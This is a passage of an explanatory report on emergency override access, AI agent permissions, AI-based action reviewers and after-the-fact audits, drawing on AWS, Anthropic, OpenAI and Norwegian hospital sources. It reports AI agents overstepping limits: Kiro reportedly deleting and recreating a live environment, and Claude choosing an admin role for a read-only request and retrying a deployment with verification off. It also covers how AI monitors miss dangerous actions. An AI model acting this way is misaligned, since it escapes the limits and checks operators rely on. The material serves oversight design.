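A company can instead give the agent its own identity. It can then require approval for steps that the engineer could take alone, and revoke the agent's access without revoking the engineer's. But an agent can run around the clock, so an identity without an end date becomes standing access, and each grant should end with the task. If a log shows only the agent's name, auditors also can't tell from it who assigned the task. AWS recommends a dedicated role for each type of agent, labelled as an agent's. When the agent works for a particular user, it passes along that user's details without using the user's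 credentials.

Companies need to check that these labels are present. AWS runs servers that connect agents to its services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools. Requests through these servers carry a marker, and customers can write rules that allow or deny all marked requests. A customer that runs its own server has to change the server's code to add the marker. AWS's logs also show the labels on an agent's role mainly for administrative calls, so a company that keeps its system prompts in a database should test whether the logs identify an agent's edit as the agent's.

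### The Cost Explorer interruption

AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, was interrupted in mid-December 2025. On 19 February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused the interruption, citing four unnamed people familiar with the matter. Amazon disputed this the next day. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account.

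| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error involving a misconfigured role, which could have happened with any tool or by hand |
| Permissions | AI tools had the same permissions as their operator | The engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" |
| Approval | The engineers needed no second approval, though such changes normally would | By default, Kiro asks its user before acting |
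| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Extent | A system that customers use | One service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Other events | An earlier outage involved Amazon Q Developer, another AI coding tool | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" |

The two accounts are compatible on the main point. If the role was too broad and the agent inherited it, both the misconfiguration and the agent's choice contributed. A person with the same role could have done the same damage, as Amazon says, but might well have hesitated before deleting a live environment. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion.

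The second event is harder to judge. Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, reports that three employees described it and that Amazon first said it had affected no customer-facing service. Amazon later denied only that it had affected AWS. An incident in an internal system would fit both statements, but Amazon has not said there was one.

Neither side describes a declared emergency, so this was unilateral access through an overly broad role rather than break-glass access. An emergency grant can deliberately give an agent similarly broad access. For example, an agent working for one of Emarsys's on-call engineers would have an owner's powers over the whole project.

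Kiro normally asks before acting, but this would not have reduced the role's permissions. Its documentation describes a supervised mode, in which the user reviews the agent's changes, and an autopilot mode. The agent has the same capabilities in both, and the documentation warns that supervised mode is "not a security control".

### What Amazon changed

Amazon announced additional safeguards, including staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack noted that the company had not specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. Even with peer review, if a colleague approves an engineer's request for a role and an agent then inherits it, nobody besides the engineer has had a chance to question a decision to delete something.

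Later statements have not settled this. In March 2026, after a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relayed another Financial Times report, which said that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false. It said that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, and that in that case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki.

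*Amazon’s Internal Probe*, a blog post by the software vendor SoftwareSeni, quotes Steve Tarcza, a director at Amazon's retail business, describing a stricter practice in which "every mutating step that an AI might do requires a human to approve it". A mutating step is one that changes something. The quotation is second-hand, and Amazon's announcements contain no such rule.

The most detailed later account is *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), from the team that runs the live service behind Kiro. It describes an agent that investigates the team's alarms through read-only accounts. Reads make up 96.9% of its tool calls. After an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent posted a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and the on-call engineer decided what to do. The post is promotional and describes one team on a night when the agent did well,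 so it is weak evidence about the rest of AWS. Still, it suggests that an agent can do much of the useful work in an emergency without permission to change anything.

AWS publishes a pattern for the repair itself, in which the agent writes a fix and submits it as a proposed change. If a developer reviews and approves the change, the ordinary deployment system deploys it.

### When approval becomes a reflex

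Requiring a person to approve each of an agent's commands is less safe than it seems, because people soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the permission prompts in the company's coding agent. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. Both figures come from Anthropic's own product data and are given without a sample size or period, so the difference may not be a trend.

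Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they give more attention to a whole plan than to single commands. Some of those rejections probably came from people who just preferred another approach.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. During each coding session, it replaced one permission prompt with the text of a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

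The testers were not working on their own systems and had little to lose, so an engineer repairing a live service might do better, though she might do worse if she were exhausted and in a hurry. Budichenko (2026), in *AI Agents for Incident Response*, claims that people "rubber-stamp AI suggestions" during incidents, but this is a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement. Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish its result because it was announcing an automated check to replace most of these prompts. Even if the true rate of refusal were three times as high, most of the dangerous commands would have got through.

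In OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) tested a separate AI agent that approves or denies requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to act outside its restricted workspace. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had already approved, taken from the company's internal use in March 2026. The figure therefore measures agreement with people, and if those people approved by reflex, it is weak evidence that the requests were safe.

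Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. This style of supervision can work well for unreleased code, but on a live service the interruption may come after the change has reached users.

### An AI reviewer as the second person

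An AI reviewer answers in seconds at any hour, which removes most of the delay that justifies bypassing approval. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline in long sessions. An AI reviewer also doesn't always take the place of a careful human. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent-written changes that GitHub projects accepted in May and June 2026 and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer.

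The main technical objection is that reviewers may share the same blind spots. Anthropic's figures allow a rough test. The automated check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those (about 5%). If human and automated mistakes had been independent, the testers should have caught about 16. Adding these inattentive testers to the automated check would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

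Two AI models with similar training might make the same mistakes even more often. Somarouthu's team puts ambiguous questions to models from three providers and treats disagreement as a reason to gather more evidence. This should help, although the team has not published how often the models make the same mistake.

Performance is also worse on some real cases than on staged ones. An earlier version of Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. Such mistakes could be common during outages, because instructions are often vague then.

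The other objection is that a model faces no consequences for what it approves. A human approver attaches their name to the decision, can explain it at the later review and may face consequences for approving something reckless. That prospect helps deter a malicious insider from asking. The model's instructions are also production AI configuration, so a company would need two people to approve any edit to them. Otherwise one person could change what the model accepts.

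For these reasons, an AI reviewer shouldn't count as the second person in two-person control. Trębacz and colleagues caution that their reviewer doesn't guarantee security. An AI reviewer can still reduce the risk when no human reviewer can be reached. In the earlier invented example, human review justified a twelve-minute wait. If an AI reviewer gave two-thirds of the same protection in a few seconds, waiting for a human would remove only another $20,000 of risk, which would justify a four-minute wait. The engineer could reasonably go ahead sooner and have a human check in the morning.

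Cloudflare uses AI review to add human review rather than replace it. The AI reviewer checks changes across the company's whole codebase against internal engineering rules, and the company requires an additional manual review when a change seems to break one. Cloudflare says the rules would have stopped the faulty code behind both of its 2025 outages, though engineers wrote some of the rules in response to those outages. The design is still sound, because a false alarm takes up a colleague's time and a missed fault leaves the normal safeguards in place.

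### Limits for an agent on call

An agent that helps in emergencies should have its own identity, and its role should be narrower than the engineer's. According to AWS News (2026), AWS advises assuming that an agent could use every permission it has at machine speed and without human judgement. Companies should therefore decide what damage they could accept and set the permissions accordingly.

Agents also shouldn't choose their own privileges. Anthropic reports that when an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude selected a role with full administrative control. In another case, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs. An automated check blocked both actions. In a third case, from Anthropic's incident log, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with verification turned off. An emergency override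 should therefore require something only a person can supply, such as a touch on a physical security key.

Destructive changes need a person's approval. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even as it promotes its automated check. The sources give less direct support for requiring approval to loosen safeguards. OpenAI designed its reviewer to block actions that weaken security settings, and Anthropic's check blocks attempts to disable logging, but neither company mentions filter thresholds or system prompts. Loosening either should also require a person's approval, because a weakened filter can go unnoticed for a long time.

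In the 3 a.m. case, the agent could read the filter's scores and version history, trace the false refusals to the evening update and prepare to restore the older version. Restoring it would remove the new protection against disguised chemistry requests, so the agent should not do it alone. The engineer would see one proposed change, with a note of the protection it would remove, instead of fifty separate commands. If she approved it, the agent would receive permission for that change only, and the log would record both her name and the agent's.

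## What happens in the review afterwards

By morning, the 3 a.m. change has already affected users, but only the engineer who made it has assessed it. In the review, someone else assesses it too.

### From the alert to an owner

The review starts with an alert, which the system sends as soon as the engineer uses the override. Before judging the new threshold, the security officer who receives the alert has to find out whether the engineer herself is using the account, for example by phoning her on a number from the staff directory, and whether a real incident matches her stated reason. If either check fails, he should suspend the account and undo the change. Google Cloud describes continuously monitoring temporary grants and what people do while they hold them, partly to detect compromised accounts. A start-up with nobody else awake can have software check that the incident is open and the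 engineer is on call, and wake a colleague only if something doesn't match.

A reviewer then gathers evidence, preferably from systems the engineer can't edit. He needs the log of her commands, the snapshots of the configuration, the incident ticket and the phone records that show whether she tried to reach both approvers. For checking access to patient records after the fact, *Audit-based Compliance Control (AC2) for EHR Systems*, by Dekker, den Hartog and Etalle, calls for a login that proves who acted, a time stamp on each action and protection against tampering. The engineer's written reason is less useful than it should be, because people in a hurry write little, and hospital logs contain many reasons that explain nothing.

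For an AI service, the evidence includes users' conversations, which the reviewer has to save before the company's normal deletion schedule removes them. Hospitals have a similar problem with their logs. *Loggføring av aktivitet og kontroll av logger* (Hovind, 2025) sets the rules for Sørlandet Hospital in southern Norway, which keeps its logs of access to patient records for at least 24 months. The hospital also keeps security logs for 24 months, though the legal minimum is three months, partly because some breaches take a long time to detect. Only a log controller and a few others with a defined role can open the patient-record logs. An AI company should be similarly strict about who may read conversations for a review, and should log that access too.

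The reviewer should not be the engineer, anyone who reports to her, or a manager who told her to make the change. But people far enough removed from the work to be impartial may not understand the change. At Sørlandet Hospital, staff who control the logs pick out unusual accesses, and the employee's own clinic decides whether they were lawful. The clinic knows what the job requires, though it may want to protect a valued colleague. For a safety filter, a security officer could judge whether the engineer needed the access, and a filter specialist who had no part in the update or the repair could judge the threshold.

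The review deadline should depend on what the change did. If a safeguard is still relaxed, a colleague should check the setting within hours, even if the full review takes several days. The system should report an overdue review to a named manager. Dekker and colleagues' policy language can express duties that follow an action, such as notifying a particular doctor within two days, so software can check whether people have met them.

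The reviewer judges whether the engineer needed the override and whether she kept its use within the right scope. She needed it if waiting for approval would probably have done more harm than acting alone, given what she knew at the time. She stayed within scope if she took no more access and changed no more than the emergency required. An engineer who repairs a fault and then uses the rest of a two-hour grant to tidy up unrelated settings needed the override but exceeded the scope.

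If the reviewer suspects misuse, a manager should take over, because engineers will be less candid with a reviewer who also decides on punishments. At the Norwegian hospital SiV, unlawfully viewing a patient's record can lead to a personnel case, a case before the health supervisor and, at worst, a criminal case. The hospital may also have to inform the data-protection regulator and the patient.

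Whatever the reviewers conclude about the engineer, the owners still need to decide whether to revert her change or put it through normal approval, since a reasonable stopgap may be a poor permanent setting. An approver should treat the change as new, even if it has run for several hours without complaints.

Lastly, the reviewer gives each cause a named owner and a due date. The fault in the filter is one cause, and the approvers' failure to answer their phones is another. If the company repairs the filter but never asks why neither approver answered, the next fault at night will probably lead to another override.

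### Questions about an AI configuration change

A reviewer of a change to AI configuration should be able to answer these questions:

- Who made the change, and under which identity? If an AI agent ran the commands, who started it, and what did that person approve?
- What was the full configuration before and after, according to the snapshots?
- When did the change take effect, and when did it stop affecting users, including those with open conversations?
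- Which users did the service answer while the safeguard was altered, and through which products?
- What did those users receive that the approved configuration would have blocked or answered differently?
- Did the change weaken any other safeguard, or stop the service from logging something?
- Could a narrower or more easily reversible change have worked?
- How long would approval have taken, and what harm would the delay have done?
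- Does the company need to tell customers, users or a regulator?
- What is running now, and who approved it?

The questions about users take the most work, and the amount depends on the kind of setting that was changed. If the service stores each message's filter score, a reviewer can list exactly which messages a higher threshold let through. A reviewer can't make such a list for an edit to the system prompt, because the edit may have influenced every answer given while it was live. Replaying the old conversations with the approved prompt helps only partly, since a model can give different answers to the same question even when the prompt hasn't changed.

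The reviewer may therefore have to read a random sample. If he reads 300 conversations and finds no harmful answer, he can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the conversations were harmful. If the service handled 70,000 conversations during the change, up to 700 could still have been harmful. To find rare but serious harms, he also needs to search specifically for conversations about dangerous subjects.

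### The record for the 3 a.m. change

Suppose the engineer used the emergency override to raise the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 at 3:20 a.m., and the day team replaced her setting at 10:20. If 100 messages an hour scored between 0.8 and 0.9, as in the earlier example, her change let through about 700 messages. A completed record might look like this (the other details are also invented).

| Item | Entry |
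|---|---|
| Alert | Sent at 3:20 a.m. to the security and filter teams. A security officer phoned the engineer at 3:31 and confirmed her identity and the incident. |
| Stated reason | "Painkiller questions refused since last night's update; raising threshold from 0.8 to 0.9; neither approver reachable" |
| Change | Threshold raised for all users. Filter version, prompt, model and routing stayed the same. |
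| Evidence | Command log, configuration snapshots, filter scores, incident ticket, and phone records of calls to both approvers at 3:09 and 3:14. |
| Reviewers | A security officer, and a filter specialist who worked on neither the update nor the repair. |
| Deadlines | Threshold checked by 9 a.m.; full review within three working days. The reviewers met both. |
| Users served | 640 users sent the 700 messages that the old threshold would have blocked. |
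| Effect on users | 655 messages were harmless, mostly medical questions. The model itself refused 41 of the other 45. Four received answers that the filter should have prevented, and the abuse team is examining those accounts. |
| Verdict on need | Justified, but a close decision. The older filter lacked protection against disguised chemistry requests, and no approver was due before 8 a.m. |
| Verdict on scope | She changed nothing unrelated. The new threshold covered every subject, although the fault affected only medical questions, because the tool offered no narrower option. |
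| Outcome | Emergency threshold rejected as a permanent setting. A repaired filter went live at 10:20 with the threshold at 0.8, after normal approval. |
| Causes and owners | The filter's tests lacked ordinary medical questions (filter lead, one week). Neither approver answered (on-call manager, two days). The tool can't limit a threshold change to one subject (tools lead, one month). |

A stricter reviewer could have rejected the verdict on need. Under the earlier invented figures for a loosened filter, skipping review added $1.5 million of risk, while waiting from 3:20 until 8 a.m. would have cost $1.4 million at $5,000 a minute. By a narrow margin, the engineer should have waited. Few real companies know these quantities well enough to settle such a close case. Records of completed reviews would help by showing how often hurried changes turn out badly and how much harm they do.

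Reading all 700 messages at 20 seconds each takes almost four hours, and the reviewers still have to check the logs and talk to the engineer. A review like this could easily take a full working day.

### Auditing every grant

According to Google Cloud's description from June 2024, every temporary grant for Google's most sensitive production roles is manually audited afterwards. For foundational services, the security team audits each access to confirm that it was valid.

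Google says these audits are meant to make such grants less frequent. If engineers needed a grant because the normal administrative tools couldn't perform some operation, the audit gives Google a reason to add that operation to the tools. Google can audit every grant for the most sensitive roles because, it says, they are "exceedingly rare", but it doesn't publish how many there are or how much the audits have reduced them. For roles that run production services more generally, it requires a periodic audit of access patterns, also to remove the need for requests.

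The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is less specific in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Control AC-3(10) covers audited overrides of automated access rules. An organisation that adopts it must define the conditions that allow an override and the roles that may use one. NIST intends this for situations such as a threat to human life or to an organisation's critical work. Control AC-2(2) covers emergency accounts, which an organisation creates quickly in a crisis and may activate without the normal authorisation. The system must automatically remove or disable these accounts after a period the organisation chooses.

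Neither control sets a deadline for a person to review each use or requires an independent reviewer, so a company could adopt both and still leave its override records unread for months. Google's rule of auditing each grant is much stronger, as long as the company has enough reviewers.

### The limit set by reviewers' time

Let *K* be the number of full reviews that a company can carry out in a month, and *n* the number of emergency events. If it chooses which events to review at random, the chance that it reviews any given one is

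**q = min(1, K/n)**

Let *d* be the chance that a review detects misuse, *F* the penalty for an engineer who is caught, and *G* what she gains from the misuse. Her expected penalty is q·d·F, so the threat of review deters her if

**q·d·F ≥ G**

Suppose the company can do ten reviews a month, a review detects misuse half the time, and the penalty is ten times the gain from misuse. Deterrence then requires q × 0.5 × 10 ≥ 1, where q is the probability that an event is reviewed, so q must be at least 0.2. Ten reviews a month are therefore enough for up to 50 events.

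| Events a month | Chance of review | Expected penalty, as a multiple of the gain | Does review deter misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 5 | Yes |
| 25 | 40% | 2 | Yes |
| 50 | 20% | 1 | Just |
| 100 | 10% | 0.5 | No |
| 200 | 5% | 0.25 | No |

When there are more events than reviews, deterrence holds only up to K·d·F/G events. Faster reviews therefore help only if they stay thorough. If the company doubles its reviews to 20 a month by halving the time spent on each, and detection falls from 50% to 20%, the limit drops from 50 events to 40.

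Reducing the number of events works as well as hiring reviewers. If a company has 60 events a month and 20 of them happen because a safe proxy lacks one command, adding that command brings the company back under the limit. Google's policy of learning from each grant therefore has a second benefit, because fewer grants leave more time to review each one.

The formula assumes that the engineer rationally compares expected gains and penalties, knows roughly how likely a review is, and can't predict which events the company will review. It counts each act of misuse separately and leaves out every other way of getting caught. It also assumes she keeps the gain after she is caught. If she would lose it, the limit in this example rises from 50 events to 55.

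Above the limit, an engineer who repeatedly misuses the override still runs a considerable risk of being caught. With 100 events a month, each misuse has a 5% chance of detection, so someone who misuses the override once a month for a year has about a 46% chance of being caught at least once. That may deter a cautious person, although much of the harm could happen before anyone notices.

The assumption about penalties doesn't hold for outsiders. Dekker and colleagues stress that review after the fact works only if users can't vanish after an illegal act, and they mention employment contracts as one way to hold them accountable. An intruder who has stolen an engineer's login has no contract, so *F* is close to zero and review won't deter him. The company needs the immediate alert to catch him, and preferably a second approver to stop him. An AI agent can't be punished either, so the penalty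 has to apply to whoever gave it access.

Deterrence also doesn't prevent honest mistakes. A company that reviews ten of 50 emergency changes may deter misuse, but the other 40 go unexamined, and some of those may have left a safeguard weaker than anyone intended. After every change that loosens a safeguard, the company should at least quickly check what is now running. It can save full reviews for judging how people used their access.

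### What audit games add

Reviewing events at random treats them all alike. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) studies how an auditor should divide limited time when some violations are more tempting or more harmful than others. Its motivating example is a hospital that checks whether employees had good reason to open patients' records.

Their model is what economists call a Stackelberg game, in which the hospital moves first. It commits to a probability of auditing each possible target and to a level of punishment, and the employee then chooses the violation that suits her best. Knowing the strategy doesn't let her defeat it, because she still can't tell which cases the auditor will pick. An AI company could likewise tell its engineers how likely a review is for each kind of emergency change. Keeping these probabilities secret would gain the company little, since people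 who underestimate the risk of review are not deterred by it.

If the employee attacks a target that the hospital audits with probability *p*, her expected payoff is

**p·(Uₐ − x) + (1 − p)·Uᵤ**

Here *Uₐ* is what the violation is worth to her if the hospital audits it, *Uᵤ* is what it is worth otherwise, and *x* is the punishment. If both equal *G*, her payoff is *G* − *p*·*x*, so the audit deters her when *p*·*x* ≥ *G*. This is the deterrence formula above with perfect detection, because Blocki and colleagues assume an audit always catches the violation.

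Except in some extreme cases, the auditor's best strategy is to ignore targets that would be unattractive even without an audit. The auditor gives each remaining target just enough attention that attacking it is no better for the employee than her best alternative. In practice, a company should review events in proportion to how tempting they are.

Suppose a company has 100 emergency events a month, too many for ten random reviews to deter misuse. Twenty of them loosen a safeguard, and misusing one of these would be worth *G*. The other 80 are narrow changes, such as blocking one internet address, and misusing one would be worth a tenth as much. With the same penalty and rate of detection as before, the company must review 20% of the loosening changes, or four a month, and 2% of the others, or fewer than two, so six reviews a month can deter both kinds of misuse. This works only if the tool,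 not the engineer, classifies each change.

Raising the penalty would also save reviewing time. In the simple formula, doubling *F* raises the limit from 50 events to 100. Blocki and colleagues account for the harm a higher penalty does, because a workplace where people fear punishment becomes less productive. In their model, the organisation loses that productivity whether or not it catches anyone.

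There is some evidence from Norwegian hospitals that fear of being logged can deter people from necessary access. Hystad's (2014) master's thesis on access to electronic patient records, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, cites a study in which 5.1% of respondents had at least once avoided reading information they should have read because the system could trace them. In later research, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of logging had stopped them in this way. Both results are self-reported, and neither measures harm to patients. Still, an engineer who fears the review might similarly leave a harmful setting running until morning. Companies should keep severe penalties for dishonesty and clear misuse, and make it known that nobody will lose their job over a sincere mistake in a declared emergency.

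Zhao and Johnson (2010) also use a game-theoretic model in *Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives* and reach a related conclusion. They propose letting employees escalate their access when they need it, subject to audits, and adding incentives that align each employee's interest with the firm's. In an earlier paper they modelled break-glass access specifically, but according to Blocki and colleagues, they solved the game only for particular assumptions about what each side gains.

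The original audit game has one auditor who can inspect one target. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends it to several auditors who may each handle only certain cases, such as managers who audit only their own reports. These restrictions can reduce the effective capacity *K*. Suppose a company does ten reviews a month, five by a prompt specialist and five by a routing specialist. If all 50 events that month are prompt changes, the chance that an event gets a competent review is 10% instead of 20%, which is too low to deter misuse.

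The theory fits real reviews only loosely. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives efficient audit policies for its own version of the problem, but leaves open how to extend their guarantees to more complex penalties and to audits that give noisy or partial answers. A review of an AI configuration change is nearly always noisy, since the reviewer has to guess what the engineer knew and intended. Audit games are useful for deciding where to spend reviewing time, but there is little reason to trust their exact probabilities, because no AI company has published the gains, penalties or detection rates needed to calculate them.

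### Letting software check the justification

Software can also save time by checking the routine parts of a justification. In Dekker and colleagues' system, audit-based compliance control, the computer checks who a user is but leaves most permission checks until afterwards. If an auditor asks about an action, the user must submit a formal proof, based on logged events, that the rules allowed it. Software helps the user construct the proof, and a separate, simpler program checks it.

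In the paper's example, a patient, Alice, arrives ill while her own doctor is off duty. Another doctor, Diana, reads her record and has a nurse give her a drug before anyone has recorded the necessary permissions. Half an hour later, when Alice feels better, she registers as Diana's patient, and at the end of the shift Diana formally authorises the nurse. The log then contains what Diana and the nurse need to justify their actions.

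An AI company could use the same approach for facts that a computer can verify. It could require an engineer to show that she was on call, that the incident was open, that she phoned both approvers and that the new threshold stayed within a set limit. A person would then judge only whether the change was sensible.

Dekker and colleagues propose such checks for both everyday and emergency access in hospitals. They acknowledge that the method doesn't prevent misbehaviour, and they consider it unsuitable for systems that need robust guarantees, such as military ones. It also seems a poor fit for everyday changes to an AI service's safeguards, because one bad edit can affect every user before an auditor asks about it. Permission obtained afterwards needs a time stamp, so that an auditor can tell a colleague's honest late approval from a favour to a friend.

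### Scoring 7.3 million record lookups

Statistical scoring ranks events by how unusual they are, which can help reviewers decide which ones to open. Oslo University Hospital tried it on patient record lookups in a pilot that Grimnes led and describes in *Mønstergjenkjenningsprosjektet ved Oslo universitetssykehus*. The hospital had 20,000 employees and more than 100 million lookups a year, and its existing checks worked poorly. Random spot checks found violations only by luck, and complaints from patients who had seen their logs rarely led to a finding. Checking lookups of well-known people worked best, but it did nothing for the average patient.

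The pilot analysed about 7.3 million lookups from the second half of 2011, counting repeated views of one patient by one employee within an hour as a single lookup. The software scored each lookup by comparing it with what staff normally did. Opening a colleague's record raised the score, as did an unusual combination of employee and patient departments. The score fell if the employee then wrote in the record, or if the patient was under referral at the time.

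According to Hystad, the project team devised 17 such suspicious patterns and tested eight. About 150 lookups, roughly one in 49,000, received especially high scores. Grimnes reports that the team referred 33 lookups to the heads of clinics, who followed up on 29. At least one written warning followed, but he cautions that not all 29 lookups were unauthorised.

Scoring greatly improved the search. If those 29 had been the only improper lookups, a random sample of 150 would have had less than a 0.1% chance of containing even one. But nobody checked a sample of the millions of lookups with low scores, so the real number of improper ones may have been much higher. The pilot shows that people judged a good share of the highest-scoring cases worth pursuing, but it doesn't show how many violations the method missed.

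The method took years to spread. In 2022 Grimnes was working on a log-analysis project for the hospitals of south-eastern Norway (Grimnes, Elde and Husevåg, 2022). *FHIR AuditEvent*, the paper that describes the project, notes that Norwegian law requires hospitals to check access afterwards as well as log it. Sørlandet Hospital's instruction of November 2025 makes scoring the standing control. Hovind describes how software analyses all lookups from the previous 24 months, and those with high scores then get a thorough manual check.

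There is still little good evidence on how well such tools work. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems*, Hedda, Malin and colleagues (2018) note that researchers had barely studied whether hospitals' usual auditing rules find inappropriate behaviour. A more recent paper, *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*, says that tests on real audit logs are rare. One exception is *Behavior analysis in the medical sector* (2018), which analysed the break-glass log of a large Dutch hospital to help it detect possible misuse.

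When AI companies have many events to review, they could use scoring in place of random spot checks, for instance to search thousands of an agent's commands or pick out conversations for a reviewer to read. In the 3 a.m. case, the reviewers could sort the 700 messages by subject and start with chemistry. They shouldn't rely on the faulty filter's scores for this, since those scores caused the incident. They should also review some events at random, because an insider who knows what the software looks for can make misuse resemble ordinary work.

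Scoring works less well for emergency configuration changes themselves. A company that makes 50 such changes a month has little data to show what is normal, and a legitimate emergency is unusual by definition. Software also can't decide whether an engineer needed to act alone. In Oslo, the heads of clinics, who knew the work, still made that judgement.

Grimnes considers it a strength that the method learns from what staff do instead of from rules written in advance. A geriatrician who opens a child's record gets a low score if such lookups are common at the hospital. But this could hide a bad habit. If most engineers use the emergency override to save time, the software will learn to give that a low score too.

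## How often emergency paths are used

If engineers use the emergency override mainly to save time, it has become an ordinary way around two-person control. A company can watch for this by tracking its emergency share, the proportion of all changes or accesses that go through the emergency path:

**emergency share = E/N**

For changes, *E* is the number of emergency changes in a period and *N* is the total number of changes in that period, including the emergency ones. A company should calculate the share of accesses separately, because one access may lead to twenty changes or none.

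### What to count

Suppose an AI company makes 40 emergency changes to its live configuration in a 30-day month. Its emergency share could be less than 1% or as high as 40%, depending on what it counts.

| What the company counts | All changes | Emergency changes | Emergency share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change, including an automatic update every five minutes | 8,840 | 40 | 0.5% |
| Changes made by people | 200 | 40 | 20% |
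| People's changes to prompts and safety filters | 30 | 12 | 40% |

The automatic updates arrive as often as Cloudflare's bot-detection files did in 2025, too often for anyone to approve each one. Including them only makes the share look small, so *N* should count only the changes that normally need a second person's approval. The company should also calculate a separate share for its safeguards, where a bad change can do the most harm.

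The emergency tool's log shows only declared overrides. If it lists 40 among 200 changes made by people, and a comparison of live and approved settings finds ten more changes that nobody declared, the share that bypassed normal approval rises from 20% to about 24% (50 of 210). The company should report declared and undeclared changes separately, because a stricter override procedure might reduce declared overrides by leading people to make undeclared changes instead.

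A team can count emergency use by change, to measure the reviewers' workload, or by emergency, to measure how often engineers couldn't wait for approval. For example, an engineer who sets a threshold to 0.9, then 0.92, then 0.88 during one night has made three unreviewed changes in one emergency.

Neither number accounts for how long a change stays live. The flag that switched off Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers on its contractors' platforms would count as one change, although it stayed on for eleven months. A company could therefore add up the hours that unreviewed settings spend live. If colleagues check each of 40 emergency changes within half an hour, the total is at most 20 hours. One forgotten change that stays live and unreviewed for 30 days adds 720 hours.

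A small company's monthly share of emergency changes can also vary widely by chance. If three of its 20 changes in a month were emergencies, the share is 15%, but the long-run share could plausibly be from 3% to 38%. The company would need many months of records to tell whether the share was rising.

The share can also fall because the company has loosened its normal rules. Sørlandet Hospital in Norway gave staff wider ordinary access to patient records than it had first wanted, partly because they found the exceptions cumbersome, Hystad reports. *Experience-Based Access Management* (Gunter, Liebovitz and Malin, 2011) distinguishes the ideal access model from the one an organisation enforces, and proposes using experience to reconcile the two. A low emergency share is a sign of good control only if the enforced rules are close to the ideal ones.

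### What AI companies publish

No major AI developer appears to have published the number of emergency changes to its production configuration, or their share of all changes. Anthropic has described two-party control over its model weights without saying how often anyone requests access. OpenAI's incident reports describe many urgent edits, but they cover only faults serious enough to report and don't identify which edits skipped approval.

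xAI said publicly that two edits to Grok's prompt in 2025 had gone live without proper approval. It declared neither as an emergency. Those two would be 10% of the year's edits if xAI made 20, and 0.5% if it made 400. The prompts xAI has published are too incomplete to establish the total, and other unapproved edits may have gone unnoticed.

Google comes closest to publishing a trend in emergency use. Beekley and Bird reported that the number of approved manual commands on their team halved, but those commands include routine work, and they gave no totals.

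### Exceptions in Norwegian hospitals

The most detailed counts come from Norwegian hospitals, whose record systems give staff two ways to bypass the normal access rules. The first is a general exception for lawful access that is part of ordinary work but wasn't foreseen when the rules were written. The second is an emergency path. Under the national standard for patient records, hospitals should reserve it for real emergencies.

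In DIPS, a widely used Norwegian record system, the general exception is called "green light" and the emergency path "blue light". To use green light, the user picks a reason from a list and may add a comment. To use blue light, the user must write a reason in their own words and can then see nearly all the patient's medical data. DIPS logs each path separately, and Norway's code of conduct for information security in health care requires the hospital to follow up every emergency use as a deviation from normal practice.

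Staff grant themselves access through either path without a colleague's approval. The closest equivalent at an AI company is an on-call engineer activating a temporary role alone. Hystad's thesis compiles three sets of figures.

| Where | General exception | Emergency path |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals in central Norway, one month | 54,096 uses, reported as 17% of record views | 67 uses, reported as 0.07% of record views |
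| Rikshospitalet, Oslo, reported in 2008 | About 15% of documents opened | No figure |
| Sørlandet Hospital, August and September 2013 | 33,397 uses, with no total for comparison | 180 uses |

In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined access logs from a hospital record system and concluded that staff used exceptions to the normal access controls too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. They also judged it infeasible to audit the log for misuse, because it was huge and many entries gave only a standard reason or one that explained nothing.

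Røstad later wrote a doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), which drew on audit data, workshops, observation and interviews. Hystad attributes the figures for the eight hospitals to the thesis.

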